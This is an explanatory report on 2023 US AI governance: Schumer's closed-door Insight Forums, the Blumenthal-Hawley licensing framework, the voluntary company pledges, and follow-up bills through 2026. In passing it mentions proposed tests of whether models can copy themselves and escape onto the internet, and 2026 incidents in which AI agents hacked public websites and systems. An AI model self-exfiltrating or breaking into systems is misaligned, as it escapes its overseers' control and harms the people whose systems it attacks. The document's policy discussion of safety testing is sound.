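# The Schumer AI Insight Forums and the other AI governance efforts of 2023

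## What the AI Insight Forums were and how they were meant to work with Senate committees

The AI Insight Forums were nine closed-door meetings, held from 13 September to 6 December 2023, at which US senators listened to outside experts on artificial intelligence. Chuck Schumer, a New York Democrat who was then Senate majority leader, hosted them with Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, and Todd Young, an Indiana Republican. The four made up the Senate AI Working Group. They wanted to prepare the Senate to legislate on AI within months, because they thought the technology was moving too fast for Congress to work at its usual pace.

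The forums could not receive bills, amend them or send them to a vote, and Schumer said from the start that the Senate's committees would do that work. Other AI policy efforts in the same months included public hearings, company pledges to the White House, a presidential order and an international summit in Britain.

### Why AI had no committee of its own

A Senate majority leader's power is mostly over the schedule. He works with the committee chairs to bring bills to the floor, and the presiding officer calls on him first when several senators want to speak. That lets him offer amendments before anyone else, according to the Senate web page *Majority and Minority Leaders*. In practice, only he or a senator acting for him succeeds in proposing which bills the Senate takes up, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Legislative Process on the Senate Floor*.

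Senate committees do most of the work of writing bills. They hold hearings with witnesses and then "mark up" bills, revising the text and often merging several proposals into one. They also oversee federal agencies. According to the U.S. Senate's *Committee Functions*, committees receive about 3,000 bills and resolutions in each two-year Congress and act on only a fraction of them. Senators can bypass a committee, for instance by offering a whole bill as an amendment to another one, but they seldom do. *Committee Jurisdiction and Referral in the Senate* (Oleszek, 2021) points out that even a bill that skips committee would probably need the relevant committee's support to get attention on the floor.

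A bill normally goes only to the committee with authority over its main subject, which is usually the one its text covers at greatest length. In Oleszek's example, a bill mainly about private forest land goes to the Agriculture Committee and a bill mainly about federal forest land goes to the Energy Committee, even though wildfires affect both. Two committees can share a bill, but this is rare and usually requires the Senate's unanimous consent.

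Jurisdiction over AI is even more divided than jurisdiction over forests. A bill on AI-generated campaign advertising would most likely go to the Rules Committee, which oversees federal elections and which Amy Klobuchar chaired in 2023. A bill on how federal agencies buy and use AI would go to Gary Peters's Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. Maria Cantwell's Commerce Committee, Dick Durbin's Judiciary Committee and Mark Warner's Intelligence Committee also had claims. A comprehensive AI law would cut across all five. In its May 2024 policy roadmap, the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group wrote that it was formed partly because AI did not fit neatly under any single committee, and that it set out to complement the committees' work.

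### The plan of June 2023

Schumer announced the forums on 21 June 2023 at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework* sets out a list of policy aims and a new process for turning them into legislation. The aims made up the SAFE Innovation Framework, which contained no legal text. SAFE stands for security, accountability, foundations and explainability.

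Security meant keeping powerful AI from hostile states and criminal groups, and protecting workers whose jobs it might take. Accountability covered companies that use AI to track children, exploit people with addictions or discriminate in hiring, as well as credit and payment for artists and inventors. Foundations meant democratic institutions, especially elections, where Schumer expected fabricated footage of candidates as early as 2024. Explainability meant that users should be able to find out why a system gave one answer rather than another. Schumer called this perhaps the greatest challenge of all, since even experts often don't know. He opposed forcing companies to reveal their algorithms to achieve it, arguing that this would harm innovation and help foreign adversaries.

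Schumer put innovation ahead of all of these, as the "north star". Here he mostly raised questions for the forums to answer, such as how much federal spending innovation needs, if any, and what the right balance is between private and open AI systems.

At a hearing, senators make opening statements and then question witnesses for five minutes each, often on different issues. Schumer thought this format would not produce good policy on a subject with so little legislative history, and that AI would have "evolved into something new" by the time Congress acted. He wanted a new process in which developers, critics, workers and security experts would argue with each other in one room and do years of work in months.

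In the same speech he said that committees must remain the "key drivers" of Congress's response and continue to hold hearings. The plan was for the forums to teach senators and for the committees then to write the law. Schumer had asked the committee chairs a week earlier to look for areas of agreement with their counterparts in the other party. He repeated the plan in *Majority Leader Schumer Opening Remarks For The Senate's Inaugural AI Insight Forum*, saying that legislators would listen and learn, and then rely on the committees to lead. He described no formal step for passing a forum's conclusions to a committee. Whether they reached one depended on who attended, what their staff wrote down, and what the chairs did with it.

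### How a forum ran

The four hosts moderated a discussion among experts seated at a table, and invited all other senators and Senate staff to attend. The later forums ran for about two hours in two parts. At the sixth, for example, Schumer and Young led an hour on privacy, then Heinrich and Rounds led an hour on liability, with other senators and staff in the audience, as Schumer explained in *Senator Schumer Opening Statement Sixth AI Insight Forum* (2023). The forums were closed to the public and the press, which drew criticism, including from senators.

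Participants also submitted written statements. For the eighth forum, the hosts asked for up to five pages in advance, according to *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* (Bourgon, 2023). Schumer's office posted the statements online, for example in *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*. The official roadmap links to written statements from the second forum onward but to none from the first, which was the most famous of the nine and has the thinnest documentary record.

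The ten topics Schumer listed in June became nine forums, including a separate one on elections, which he had treated under "foundations". The dates, subjects and numbers of listed participants come from the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group.

| Forum | Date (2023) | Subject | Names on the official list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 September | Inaugural forum | 31 |
| 2 | 24 October | Supporting US innovation in AI | 21 |
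| 3 | 1 November | AI and the workforce | 15 |
| 4 | 1 November | High-impact uses of AI | 16 |
| 5 | 8 November | Elections and democracy | 18 |
| 6 | 8 November | Privacy and liability | 16 |
| 7 | 29 November | Transparency, explainability, intellectual property and copyright | 19 |
| 8 | 6 December | Safeguarding against AI risks | 17 |
| 9 | 6 December | National security | 21 |

Published headcounts for the first forum differ. *Heinrich Convenes First Bipartisan Senate AI Insight Forum*, from Heinrich's office, gives 22 experts. So does *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023), the fullest independent record of the series, which the online publication Tech Policy Press updated as the forums went on. The official list has 31 names, probably because it includes colleagues who accompanied the main guests. Nine organisations have a second person on the list, such as Nick Clegg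 beside Mark Zuckerberg for Meta and Kent Walker beside Sundar Pichai for Google, and without those nine people the total is 22.

The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group put the number of experts across the whole series at "more than 150". Lazzaro (2023) counted 165 guests in the Fortune article *2023's most pleasant surprise*, and Miller's nine lists also add up to 165. The official lists have 174 entries, but five people appear twice (Alex Karp, Eric Schmidt, Eric Fanning, Ylli Bajraktari and Amanda Ballantyne), which leaves 169 individuals.

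### The first forum

Schumer counted more than 60 of the 100 senators at the 13 September forum, while Miller puts the number at more than 65. They heard Elon Musk, Bill Gates, Zuckerberg, Pichai and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, along with union presidents, civil rights leaders and a few researchers. Axios reported that the senators could not question the executives directly.

In *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks Outside Of The Inaugural Senate AI Insight Forum*, Schumer told reporters that he had asked everyone at the forum whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI, and that every hand went up. He took this as a message that Congress had to try to act.

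The show of hands is weak evidence of agreement on policy, because someone who wants a licensing agency and someone who wants a few more technical standards could both raise a hand. An Associated Press story, published in The Press Democrat as *Tech industry leaders endorse regulating artificial intelligence at rare summit in Washington*, reported that executives "loosely endorsed" regulation, with little consensus on what it would look like. The 2024 official summary is milder than Schumer's account on the day. According to the summary, attendees agreed that government has an important role in fostering innovation while establishing appropriate guardrails, which is not quite the same as agreeing to regulate.

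The first disagreement was over who would regulate AI. Some participants wanted Congress to create a new agency. Others preferred to work through existing bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a part of the Commerce Department whose technical standards are mostly voluntary. If only a few people understand AI systems well enough to regulate them, there is a case for putting them all in one agency. FedScoop quoted Rounds proposing instead that agencies share a group of AI professionals, so that not every regulator would need its own. The forum did not settle the question, and at the sixth forum, in November, Chris Lewis of the advocacy group Public Knowledge was still arguing for an expert digital regulator that could keep up with the technology.

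Federal funding caused less disagreement. Schumer reported broad support for federal help with innovation and said that one participant had put the sum at $32 billion. According to the official summary, all attendees at the second forum agreed that federal spending on AI research should reach at least $32 billion a year by fiscal year 2026.

Miller found that several senators left worried that the exercise would lead nowhere. Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, had expected a "nothingburger" but said she learned a lot.

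### Who was in the room

Before the first forum, Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Zuckerberg Lead Parade of Tech Titans to Senate AI Event* described a guest list of mainly industry officials "with a sliver of civil society groups". Miller estimated that around 60 percent of the attendees were public figures from high-profile technology companies. The official list includes the heads of the AFL-CIO, the American Federation of Teachers and the Writers Guild, so Lazzaro was wrong to write later that the first session consisted only of powerful tech executives.

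Industry's share of attendees fell considerably after the first forum. After six forums, Miller counted 108 attendees, of whom 44 came from industry, nearly 40 from civil society (a category that included think tanks and unions) and 14 from academia. If about 13 of the 22 attendees at the first forum were from industry, then so were roughly 31 of the 86 at the next five, or a little over a third. The categories may not match exactly, but the decline is clear enough. The workforce forum's 15 participants included five union leaders and four people from the technology industry. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University who attended the fourth forum, told Miller that she had been unhappy with the balance of the first forum and was glad that later ones included more diverse voices.

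The trend did not last to the ninth and final forum, on national security. Miller found only two civil society groups and one union among its 21 participants, making it perhaps the least balanced of the nine. Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union said afterwards that enforceable safeguards for civil liberties had barely taken shape for national security uses of AI, and there was little discussion at the forum of whether the government should spend more on military AI at all.

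A balanced list did not guarantee balanced speaking time either. Two hours split among 16 people is seven and a half minutes each, less any time the moderators use. Several people at the fourth forum said that Hoan Ton-That, whose company Clearview AI sells facial recognition software, got a notable share of the time. Dominique Harrison, a researcher on racial equity, wanted to say more about discrimination by banks' algorithms but ran out of time to raise her hand again.

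The format worked best when two parties disagreed about something specific. At the seventh forum, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA argued for a federal right in a person's voice and likeness, and endorsed the protections in a draft bill called the NO FAKES Act. Ben Sheffner represented the Motion Picture Association, which was not ready to support the draft and wanted it to protect free speech more strongly. A committee can act on a dispute like that because it concerns the wording of an existing draft.

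### The eighth forum and the probability of doom

The eighth forum, on the morning of 6 December, covered long-term risks. According to *Senator Schumer Opening Statement Eighth AI Insight Forum* (2023), Schumer set aside one hour for the risks and one for possible solutions. He then asked each of the 17 participants to give their "p(doom)" and "p(hope)" in thirty seconds or less. P(doom) is AI researchers' slang for the probability that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work, will end in disaster for humanity.

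Answers varied widely, and some people declined to give one, according to Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023). Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the loss of control over advanced AI, put his figure in the double digits. He told Miller that the exact number did not matter much, because any number in that range was unacceptably high. Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, declined to name a number and compared the risk to other hypothetical risks, such as physicists creating a black hole in a particle accelerator. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and investor, wrote of "vastly overhyped fears of catastrophe" in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023).

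Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, rejected the question. In his view, doom is a decision problem because people are choosing what will happen, not predicting it as they would the weather. He also noticed that several participants gave a probability of zero, and that they were almost exactly the people with a financial interest in the matter. Russell had taken a side too, as he had signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. No public record shows who gave which number. Still, a hearing with five-minute questions would probably not have made all 17 people answer at once, and the senators did learn how widely their experts disagreed.

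They did not learn the reasons behind the numbers, because thirty seconds was too short to explain them. A legislator would need those reasons to choose between Bourgon and Ng, and the second hour did not supply them either. Russell complained that nobody offered a solution to the control problem while many people denied that there was a risk. Okezue Bell, who leads the nonprofit Fidutam, said one of the most contentious issues was whether general intelligence should be the main worry, since some participants thought that dealing with discrimination and disinformation now would also reduce the later dangers.

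Schumer nevertheless ended with a list of things he thought everyone could agree on. The list, in *Senator Schumer Closing Statement Eighth AI Insight Forum* (2023), included enforceable guardrails against short-term and long-term risks, and a federal role in research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Five months later, the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group was more careful. It wrote in its summary that participants "varied substantially" in their level of concern but agreed on the need for more research, including standard baselines for assessing risk. It did not list enforceable guardrails among the points of agreement. The group's summary fits better with what participants told reporters.

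According to Miller's list, Tammy Baldwin and Alex Padilla were the only senators besides the hosts who attended any part of that session, compared with 60 or more senators in September. Staff attendance may have partly made up for this. Mike Capps, a software executive who spoke at the seventh forum, told Lazzaro that he saw around 80 congressional staffers taking notes.

### Back to the committees

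The committees began their work on AI before the forums finished. On the day of the first forum, Peters noted that several of his bills on the government's use of AI had already passed, and Cantwell told Axios that the forum was speeding up her committee's work because it brought in so much input. Around the time of the second forum, the four hosts introduced a modest bill of their own, the Artificial Intelligence Advancement Act. It would have set up a bug bounty program, which pays people to report software flaws, and required reports on subjects such as AI in finance and the military.

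When the last forum ended, Rounds said that the group had "five or six" bills in view, but he would not name them. Axios reported that he thought committees would be less willing to take up the ideas if the hosts claimed ownership of them, so it was better to hand them over quietly and take credit afterwards. This may well be sensible politics, but it makes the forums' influence hard to trace, because a committee bill that began in a forum might not mention it.

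Young had expected more disagreement over the role of government than he found. But he told an audience in November that the bipartisan effort might begin to crack once lawmakers worked through the committees and "the television cameras are turned on", MeriTalk reported. He thought labour issues were a likely source of division. If he was right, lawmakers agreed partly because the forums were closed to the public, and their agreement might not survive a public markup.

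### The other efforts of 2023 by date

On 16 May 2023 a Senate Judiciary subcommittee heard testimony from Altman, who later attended the first forum. Schumer gave his SAFE speech on 21 June. Seven AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House in July, and eight more joined them on 12 September, the day before the first forum. The Judiciary subcommittee held another AI hearing on 12 September, and its leaders, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, released their outline for a licensing law that month. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October, between the second and third forums. The Bletchley Park summit took place in Britain on 1 and 2 November, and the third and fourth forums met on its first day. The last two forums met on 6 December. The House of Representatives set up an AI task force in February 2024, the Senate hosts released their roadmap on 15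 May 2024, and the House task force reported in December 2024.

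## Public hearings and the Blumenthal-Hawley licensing proposal

On 16 May 2023, five weeks before Schumer announced the AI Insight Forums, Sam Altman of OpenAI testified under oath at a Senate hearing about how Congress should regulate companies like his. Such hearings differ from the forums in that anyone can watch, senators ask the questions, and the Senate publishes a transcript. They are also held by committees that can go on to write bills, which the forums could not do.

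Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the hearing as head of the Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, was the subcommittee's ranking member, the senior member from the minority party. Blumenthal called the hearing the first in a series "intended to write the rules of AI".

### The May hearing

*Oversight of A.I.* (2024), the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript of the hearing, lists 13 senators, four of whom did not sit on the subcommittee. They questioned three witnesses in seven-minute turns for most of three hours. Blumenthal began by playing a speech written by ChatGPT and spoken by a program that had cloned his voice from recordings of his floor speeches.

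John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each witness for two or three reforms they would make as king or queen for a day. Altman wanted a new agency that would license any AI effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could take the licence away. He also wanted safety standards that a model must pass before release, including tests of whether it can copy itself and escape onto the internet. Auditors independent of both the company and the agency would check whether models met the standards.

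Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked where the law should set the threshold. Altman said the easiest would be the amount of computing power that goes into a model, though Congress would have to adjust it as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred a threshold based on what a model can do, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents. A capability threshold is harder to write into law but closer to what people are worried about.

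Altman's plan would have restricted OpenAI less than it sounds. He told Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, that licensing was meant for much more powerful future systems and that the models of 2023 did not need it. His written statement, Altman (2023), *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, was also milder than his answers to Kennedy. It recommended "licensing or registration requirements" with incentives to comply, and did not mention a new agency. But he said that regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading companies, and that small startups and open-source projects should have lighter rules.

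Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, wanted Congress to regulate uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. Under this approach, which IBM calls precision regulation, the riskiest uses would face the strictest rules. Companies would have to test such systems for bias and tell people when they were dealing with a machine. When Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, asked if the country needed an AI agency, she said "I don't think so", because existing regulators could already act in their own fields. Asked about licences, she said some tools might need them. She later softened her position on the agency too, agreeing with Cory Booker of New Jersey that there could be a need for a specialised body to monitor AI.

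Hirono raised a serious problem with IBM's approach. A general-purpose model is hard to classify by use because the same model can write a joke or help with election fraud, and its developer does not know at release what most users will do with it.

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a longstanding critic of the AI industry's methods, went further than Altman by proposing a cabinet-level organisation and a safety review like the one the Food and Drug Administration gives new medicines. Before releasing a product to, say, 100 million people, a company would have to argue that its benefits outweighed its harms, and outside scientists would check the argument. The agency could also recall products after release. Marcus and Altman agreed on much of this, but Marcus trusted the companies less. He complained that nobody outside OpenAI knew what data had gone into GPT-4,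 then its most advanced model. He also warned of regulatory capture, in which large companies get rules that only they can afford to follow.

Hawley shared the worry about capture, saying that agencies usually end up under the control of the industries they regulate. "Why don't we just let people sue you?" he asked. He instead wanted a federal right for anyone harmed by generative AI to take the company to court. Marcus replied that a lawsuit can take a decade or more and that existing law has gaps. Hawley thought the threat of a huge claim would change companies' behaviour long before a verdict. Blumenthal had a more practical doubt about a new agency, saying that companies would "run circles around" it if it lacked enough money and scientific expertise.

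The subcommittee held its second AI hearing on 25 July 2023. The witnesses were Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Russell later attended the eighth forum. Amodei warned that within two or three years AI might help many more people carry out biological attacks.

### The five parts of the framework

Blumenthal and Hawley released their Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act in early September. AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), an entry in a database of AI laws and proposals, dates it to 7 September. The framework was a one-page outline with no bill text, though some news reports called it legislation. It combined the licensing body that Altman and Marcus had asked for with the lawsuits that Hawley preferred.

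According to the text from Senator Blumenthal's office, the proposal would require companies to register with an independent oversight body if they developed "sophisticated general-purpose" models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. To get a licence, a company would have to register information about its models and maintain programmes for risk management, testing before release, data governance and reporting of harmful incidents. The body could audit applicants. Its staff would be subject to strong conflict-of-interest rules to address fears of regulatory capture, and it might share its enforcement powers with state attorneys general.

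**Liability.** Both the oversight body and private citizens could take action against a company whose AI breached privacy, violated civil rights or caused other harms that courts recognise. Congress would also make clear that AI companies cannot use Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. The argument is that a chatbot generates its own text, while a platform mostly reproduces other people's. Altman had told Graham that OpenAI was not claiming the protection, but Marcus said nobody knew for sure whether it applied. The senators also wanted to ban some harms directly, including sexual deepfakes of real people and AI-generated child abuse material.

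**National security.** Export controls and sanctions would limit the transfer of advanced models and hardware to China, Russia and other adversaries, as well as to countries that commit gross human rights violations.

**Transparency.** Developers would disclose essential information about a model's training data, accuracy, limitations and safety, and give independent researchers the data they need to evaluate the model. Users would have a right to know when they were dealing with AI. Providers would have to watermark deepfakes or label them by some other technical means. The oversight body would run a public database of models and serious incidents.

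**Consumers and children.** A company using AI for important decisions would have to tell the people affected and let them ask for a human review. People would control how AI systems use their personal data, and generative AI involving children would face strict limits.

If the proposal had been law when OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-4, the company would have had to register, file information about the model and show that it had the four required programmes, and the oversight body could have audited it. Testing would have changed little, since Altman said OpenAI had already spent more than six months evaluating GPT-4, with outside experts looking for dangerous behaviour. Disclosure would have changed more, because OpenAI would have had to reveal at least some information about the training data.

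After release, OpenAI would have had to report serious incidents and defend itself in court if the model caused harm. Marcus told the senators about a chatbot that falsely accused a law professor of sexual harassment and cited a newspaper article that did not exist. Under the framework, a professor in that position could have sued if a court recognised the harm, and the company could not have used Section 230 as a defence. A bank that used GPT-4 to decide loan applications would have had its own duties, such as telling applicants that it used the model and offering them a human review.

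### What the senators left undefined

The outline sets no threshold for a "sophisticated" model, although Altman had suggested two ways of setting one. Its only example of a high-risk use is facial recognition. It requires testing but does not explain what result would earn a licence, or whether the oversight body could refuse one to a company that completed the paperwork but had a dangerous model. The outline does not mention a power to revoke licences, which Graham and Altman had both wanted. It also gives no budget for the oversight body, which is odd given Blumenthal's warning in May.

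CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that studies security and technology, pointed to a more basic gap, which was that the proposal didn't define the safety, responsibility and harm it wanted AI companies to address. The government needs those definitions before it can license the companies. A one-page outline can reasonably leave them for later, but much of the disagreement between Altman, Montgomery and Marcus was about them.

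### Contact with the forums

Blumenthal presented the framework at the subcommittee's third AI hearing, on 12 September, the day before the first forum. His office's *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence* quotes him thanking Schumer for being "very supportive and interested in what we are doing here". He invited criticism of the framework and said he hoped to have legislation by the end of the year.

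This contact was friendly, but the forums cannot have shaped the framework, which came out before they began. The hearings did shape it. The Washington Examiner's *Schumer AI forum draws ire of Big Tech foes in the Senate* (2023) reported that Blumenthal said testimony from industry witnesses had helped inform it.

Some companies took part in both the hearings and the first forum. Altman testified in May and attended the forum. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, testified on 12 September, and Satya Nadella, its chief executive, was at the forum the next day. The argument over licensing continued there. *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Bill Gates huddle for hours* (Jalonick and O'Brien, 2023) cited an anonymous attendee who said that IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, opposed the licensing approach that other companies favoured. Microsoft was one of those companies. The same attendee described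 broad support for some kind of independent assessment of AI systems, similar to the audits Altman had proposed in May.

Hawley stayed away from the forum, which he called a "giant cocktail party for big tech." He asked why Congress would invite "all the biggest monopolists in the world" and then shut out the public.

### The dispute over closed doors

Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat on Schumer's leadership team, made the same complaint. She told the Washington Examiner that if tech billionaires wanted to lobby for rules that would protect their near-monopolies, they could do it in public. Congress already had hearings, where witnesses sometimes take an oath and senators ask tough questions. Hawley dismissed the labour and civil rights guests as a way to make the event look better.

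Young found the criticism "unhelpful" and asked who Warren and Hawley thought was missing from the list. Rounds said the guests competed with each other and held different views. Bernie Sanders and Ted Cruz, who are far apart politically, both saw no problem with inviting the executives. Young's later remark about television cameras implied another defense of the format, that people speak more frankly without an audience.

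Warren was right about the questioning. At the first forum, each participant spoke for up to three minutes on a topic of their choice, and senators asked no direct questions. At the May hearing, Graham needed less than a minute of questioning to establish that IBM did not want a new agency. When Blumenthal asked Altman about his biggest nightmare, Altman talked about jobs. Marcus pointed out that Altman had not really answered, and Blumenthal gave him another chance. Altman then said his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world". Marcus had challenged another expert at a hearing, a setting Schumer considered poorly suited to such exchanges.

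Still, the hearing was not especially tough, and it lends some support to the argument that senators perform for cameras. Kennedy asked Altman if he would be qualified to administer the new rules, and Booker praised Altman's values. Marsha Blackburn and Amy Klobuchar joked about whether the best musicians come from Tennessee or Minnesota, and Graham interrupted Montgomery so often that she could hardly explain why existing regulators might be enough.

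The evidence that guests spoke more candidly in private is weaker. Krishna's opposition to licensing is the most specific disagreement to leak from the first forum, but Montgomery had already explained IBM's position publicly under oath. Other guests may have said more surprising things, but we can't know without a transcript.

The hearings were not clearly more balanced than the forums. Five of the nine witnesses at the three hearings worked for technology companies, which is close to industry's estimated 60 percent share of the first forum. The later forums had broader guest lists, which were a fair answer to complaints about balance but not to Warren's objection that the meetings were secret.

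Hawley mainly feared that companies would use private access to get the rules they wanted, but the hearings involved private access too. Blumenthal met Smith before the September hearing and had talked privately with Altman before the one in May. The framework then included licensing, which both OpenAI and Microsoft supported. This does not make licensing a bad idea, since Marcus also wanted it and was not trying to help the companies. But boycotting the forum did not keep the industry's preferences out of Hawley's own proposal. The critics of the forums were on firmer ground about transparency, because anyone can read a hearing transcript and see who asked for what.

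### What the two senators did next

2023 ended without the comprehensive bill Blumenthal had hoped for. In September 2025, two years after the framework, he and Hawley introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which kept the idea of government checks before release but changed most of the details. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* describes a Department of Energy programme that would test models and search them for vulnerabilities. Developers could not release an advanced system commercially until it met the programme's safety criteria. A company that skipped the programme would pay $1 million for each day its system was in use.

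The bill settles some of what the framework left open. It gives the work to an existing department and covers only models whose training takes more than 10^26 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. Altman had called this kind of threshold the easiest. GPT-4, which the senators had used as their example in 2023, would probably not have been covered. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that its training took about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the limit.

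In September 2026, after AI agents hacked into public websites and systems, Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders asking for a vote on the bill. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) quotes their letter: "Industry-led evaluations are not enough." Hawley said the Trump administration was already doing some of this testing informally and that he wanted to make sure it continued. But no AI safety bill had enough support to reach the floor, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), and President Trump opposed new restrictions on AI companies.

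Hawley also returned to the lawsuits he had proposed in May 2023. On 29 September 2026 he announced plans for a bill that would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. The next day he chaired a Homeland Security subcommittee hearing on rogue AI agents. He had invited Altman, who declined. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), OpenAI responded that the invitation had arrived only the Friday before and that the company had held "dozens of meetings in recent weeks" with members of Congress. Hawley's complaint that companies prefer private conversations looks stronger here than it did in 2023.

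The two senators have made the most progress with a much narrower bill, the GUARD Act, which they introduced in October 2025. The Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 30 April 2026, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), an announcement from Hawley's office. The bill would ban AI companions for minors and require chatbots to disclose that they are not human. It would also make it a crime for companies to knowingly or recklessly offer minors chatbots that engage in sexually explicit conduct or encourage suicide. The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI* reports that civil liberties and privacy groups have called the bill's language too broad.

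In remarks his office published as *Blumenthal-Authored Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots*, Blumenthal traced the bill to the work he and Hawley began in 2023. The connection is loose, since their framework had only a phrase about strict limits on generative AI involving children. Blumenthal gave more weight to a later hearing with parents whose children had been harmed. After the committee vote, the law firm Covington described the bill as awaiting consideration by the full Senate, and there is no sign of a floor vote since. In November 2026, senators still hoped to pass online safety measures as part of the annual defence bill (Mollenkamp 2026, *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*).

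## Company pledges, Executive Order 14110 and the Bletchley Park summit

The Blumenthal-Hawley framework has no legal force because Congress has not enacted it. Between July and November 2023, governments and companies took three other steps on AI that needed no vote in Congress. Fifteen companies made safety pledges to the White House, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, and 28 countries and the European Union agreed on a declaration at Bletchley Park in England. These steps were much faster than legislation, but they bound fewer people or bound them less firmly, and a later government could undo them more easily.

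### The company pledges

On 21 July 2023 Biden hosted Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI at the White House. The seven companies had agreed to voluntary commitments, according to the White House fact sheet reproduced in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability joined them on 12 September. The White House announcement, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), called the pledges a "bridge to government action".

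The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) gives the eight pledges in full. The first was to "red-team" major new models by having people inside and outside the company try to make them do something dangerous. Testers would check whether a model could help with biological or chemical weapons, hack, or copy itself, and whether it was biased. Companies also promised to share information about risks with each other and with governments, and to reward outsiders who report flaws. They would protect the weights of unreleased models (the numbers a model learns in training), because anyone who stole them could run the model.

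The companies also pledged to develop watermarks or similar markers for AI-generated audio and images, though not for text, and to publish a report on the abilities and limits of each major new model. The last two pledges, which were vaguer, were to prioritise research on societal risks such as discrimination and to build AI that helps with problems like cancer and climate change.

Where a pledge referred to particular models, the July text applied it only to models more powerful than anything then released, including GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. Amazon, for example, could have released a model better than its own Titan but weaker than GPT-4 without having to test it under the pledge. The September text, in the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), set the threshold at each company's own best model instead. This was probably because most of the new signatories were not building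 frontier models, so the July wording would have required very little of them.

The pledges bound only the companies that made them, and there was no penalty for breaking one. *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (O'Brien and Miller, 2023), an Associated Press report, noted that some of the pledges called for outside oversight without settling who would audit the companies or hold them accountable. Companies did face an indirect legal risk, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices and has sometimes treated a broken public promise as one, according to a law firm's analysis, *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2023). Failing to publish any report on a major new model would be a fairly clear case, but it would be much harder to show that a company had failed to "prioritize"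 research.

Both texts state that the companies intend the pledges to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The White House therefore presented them as a stopgap from the start, and its July document called them only a first step towards binding obligations.

### Schumer's answer to the pledges

Schumer praised the pledges on the day they were announced in July and promised to go further. In Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Statement On President Biden Securing Safety Commitments*, he called for legislation to "build and expand on" Biden's actions and said his SAFE Innovation Framework would be the path to it. A White House official said the administration was coordinating with efforts in Congress, according to Roll Call's *Companies have pledged safe AI development, White House says* (2023).

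After the first forum, Schumer explained why pledges would not be enough. Many of the companies in the room had signed pledges, he told reporters, but "rogue companies" would not go along on their own and would drag the others down to the lowest common denominator (Senate Democrats, *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks*). This is a good argument, because a company that spends months testing a model can lose customers to one that doesn't, so even a willing company has a reason to cut corners unless the rule applies to everyone. The companies most likely to sign were also already doing much of what the pledges asked, as OpenAI was with GPT-4.

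Going by Miller's attendance lists, at least 12 of the 15 signatories sent someone to one or more of the nine forums. The forums produced no further pledges of this kind, and Miller reports that nobody proposed any at the first forum.

The fifth forum, on elections, touched on what the watermarking pledge could achieve. With an Adobe director in the room, Yael Eisenstat of the Anti-Defamation League brought up press reports that Adobe had been selling AI-generated images of the Israel-Gaza conflict. Adobe had rightly labelled the images as synthetic when it licensed them, but Eisenstat said that labelling could not prevent all the harm once people spread them online. Meta and Microsoft had announced new voluntary measures on election content that week. Klobuchar welcomed them but said that "we can't just rely on voluntary steps".

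### What a president can order

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. It can direct how agencies use the powers and money Congress has already given them, but it cannot give them new powers or more money.

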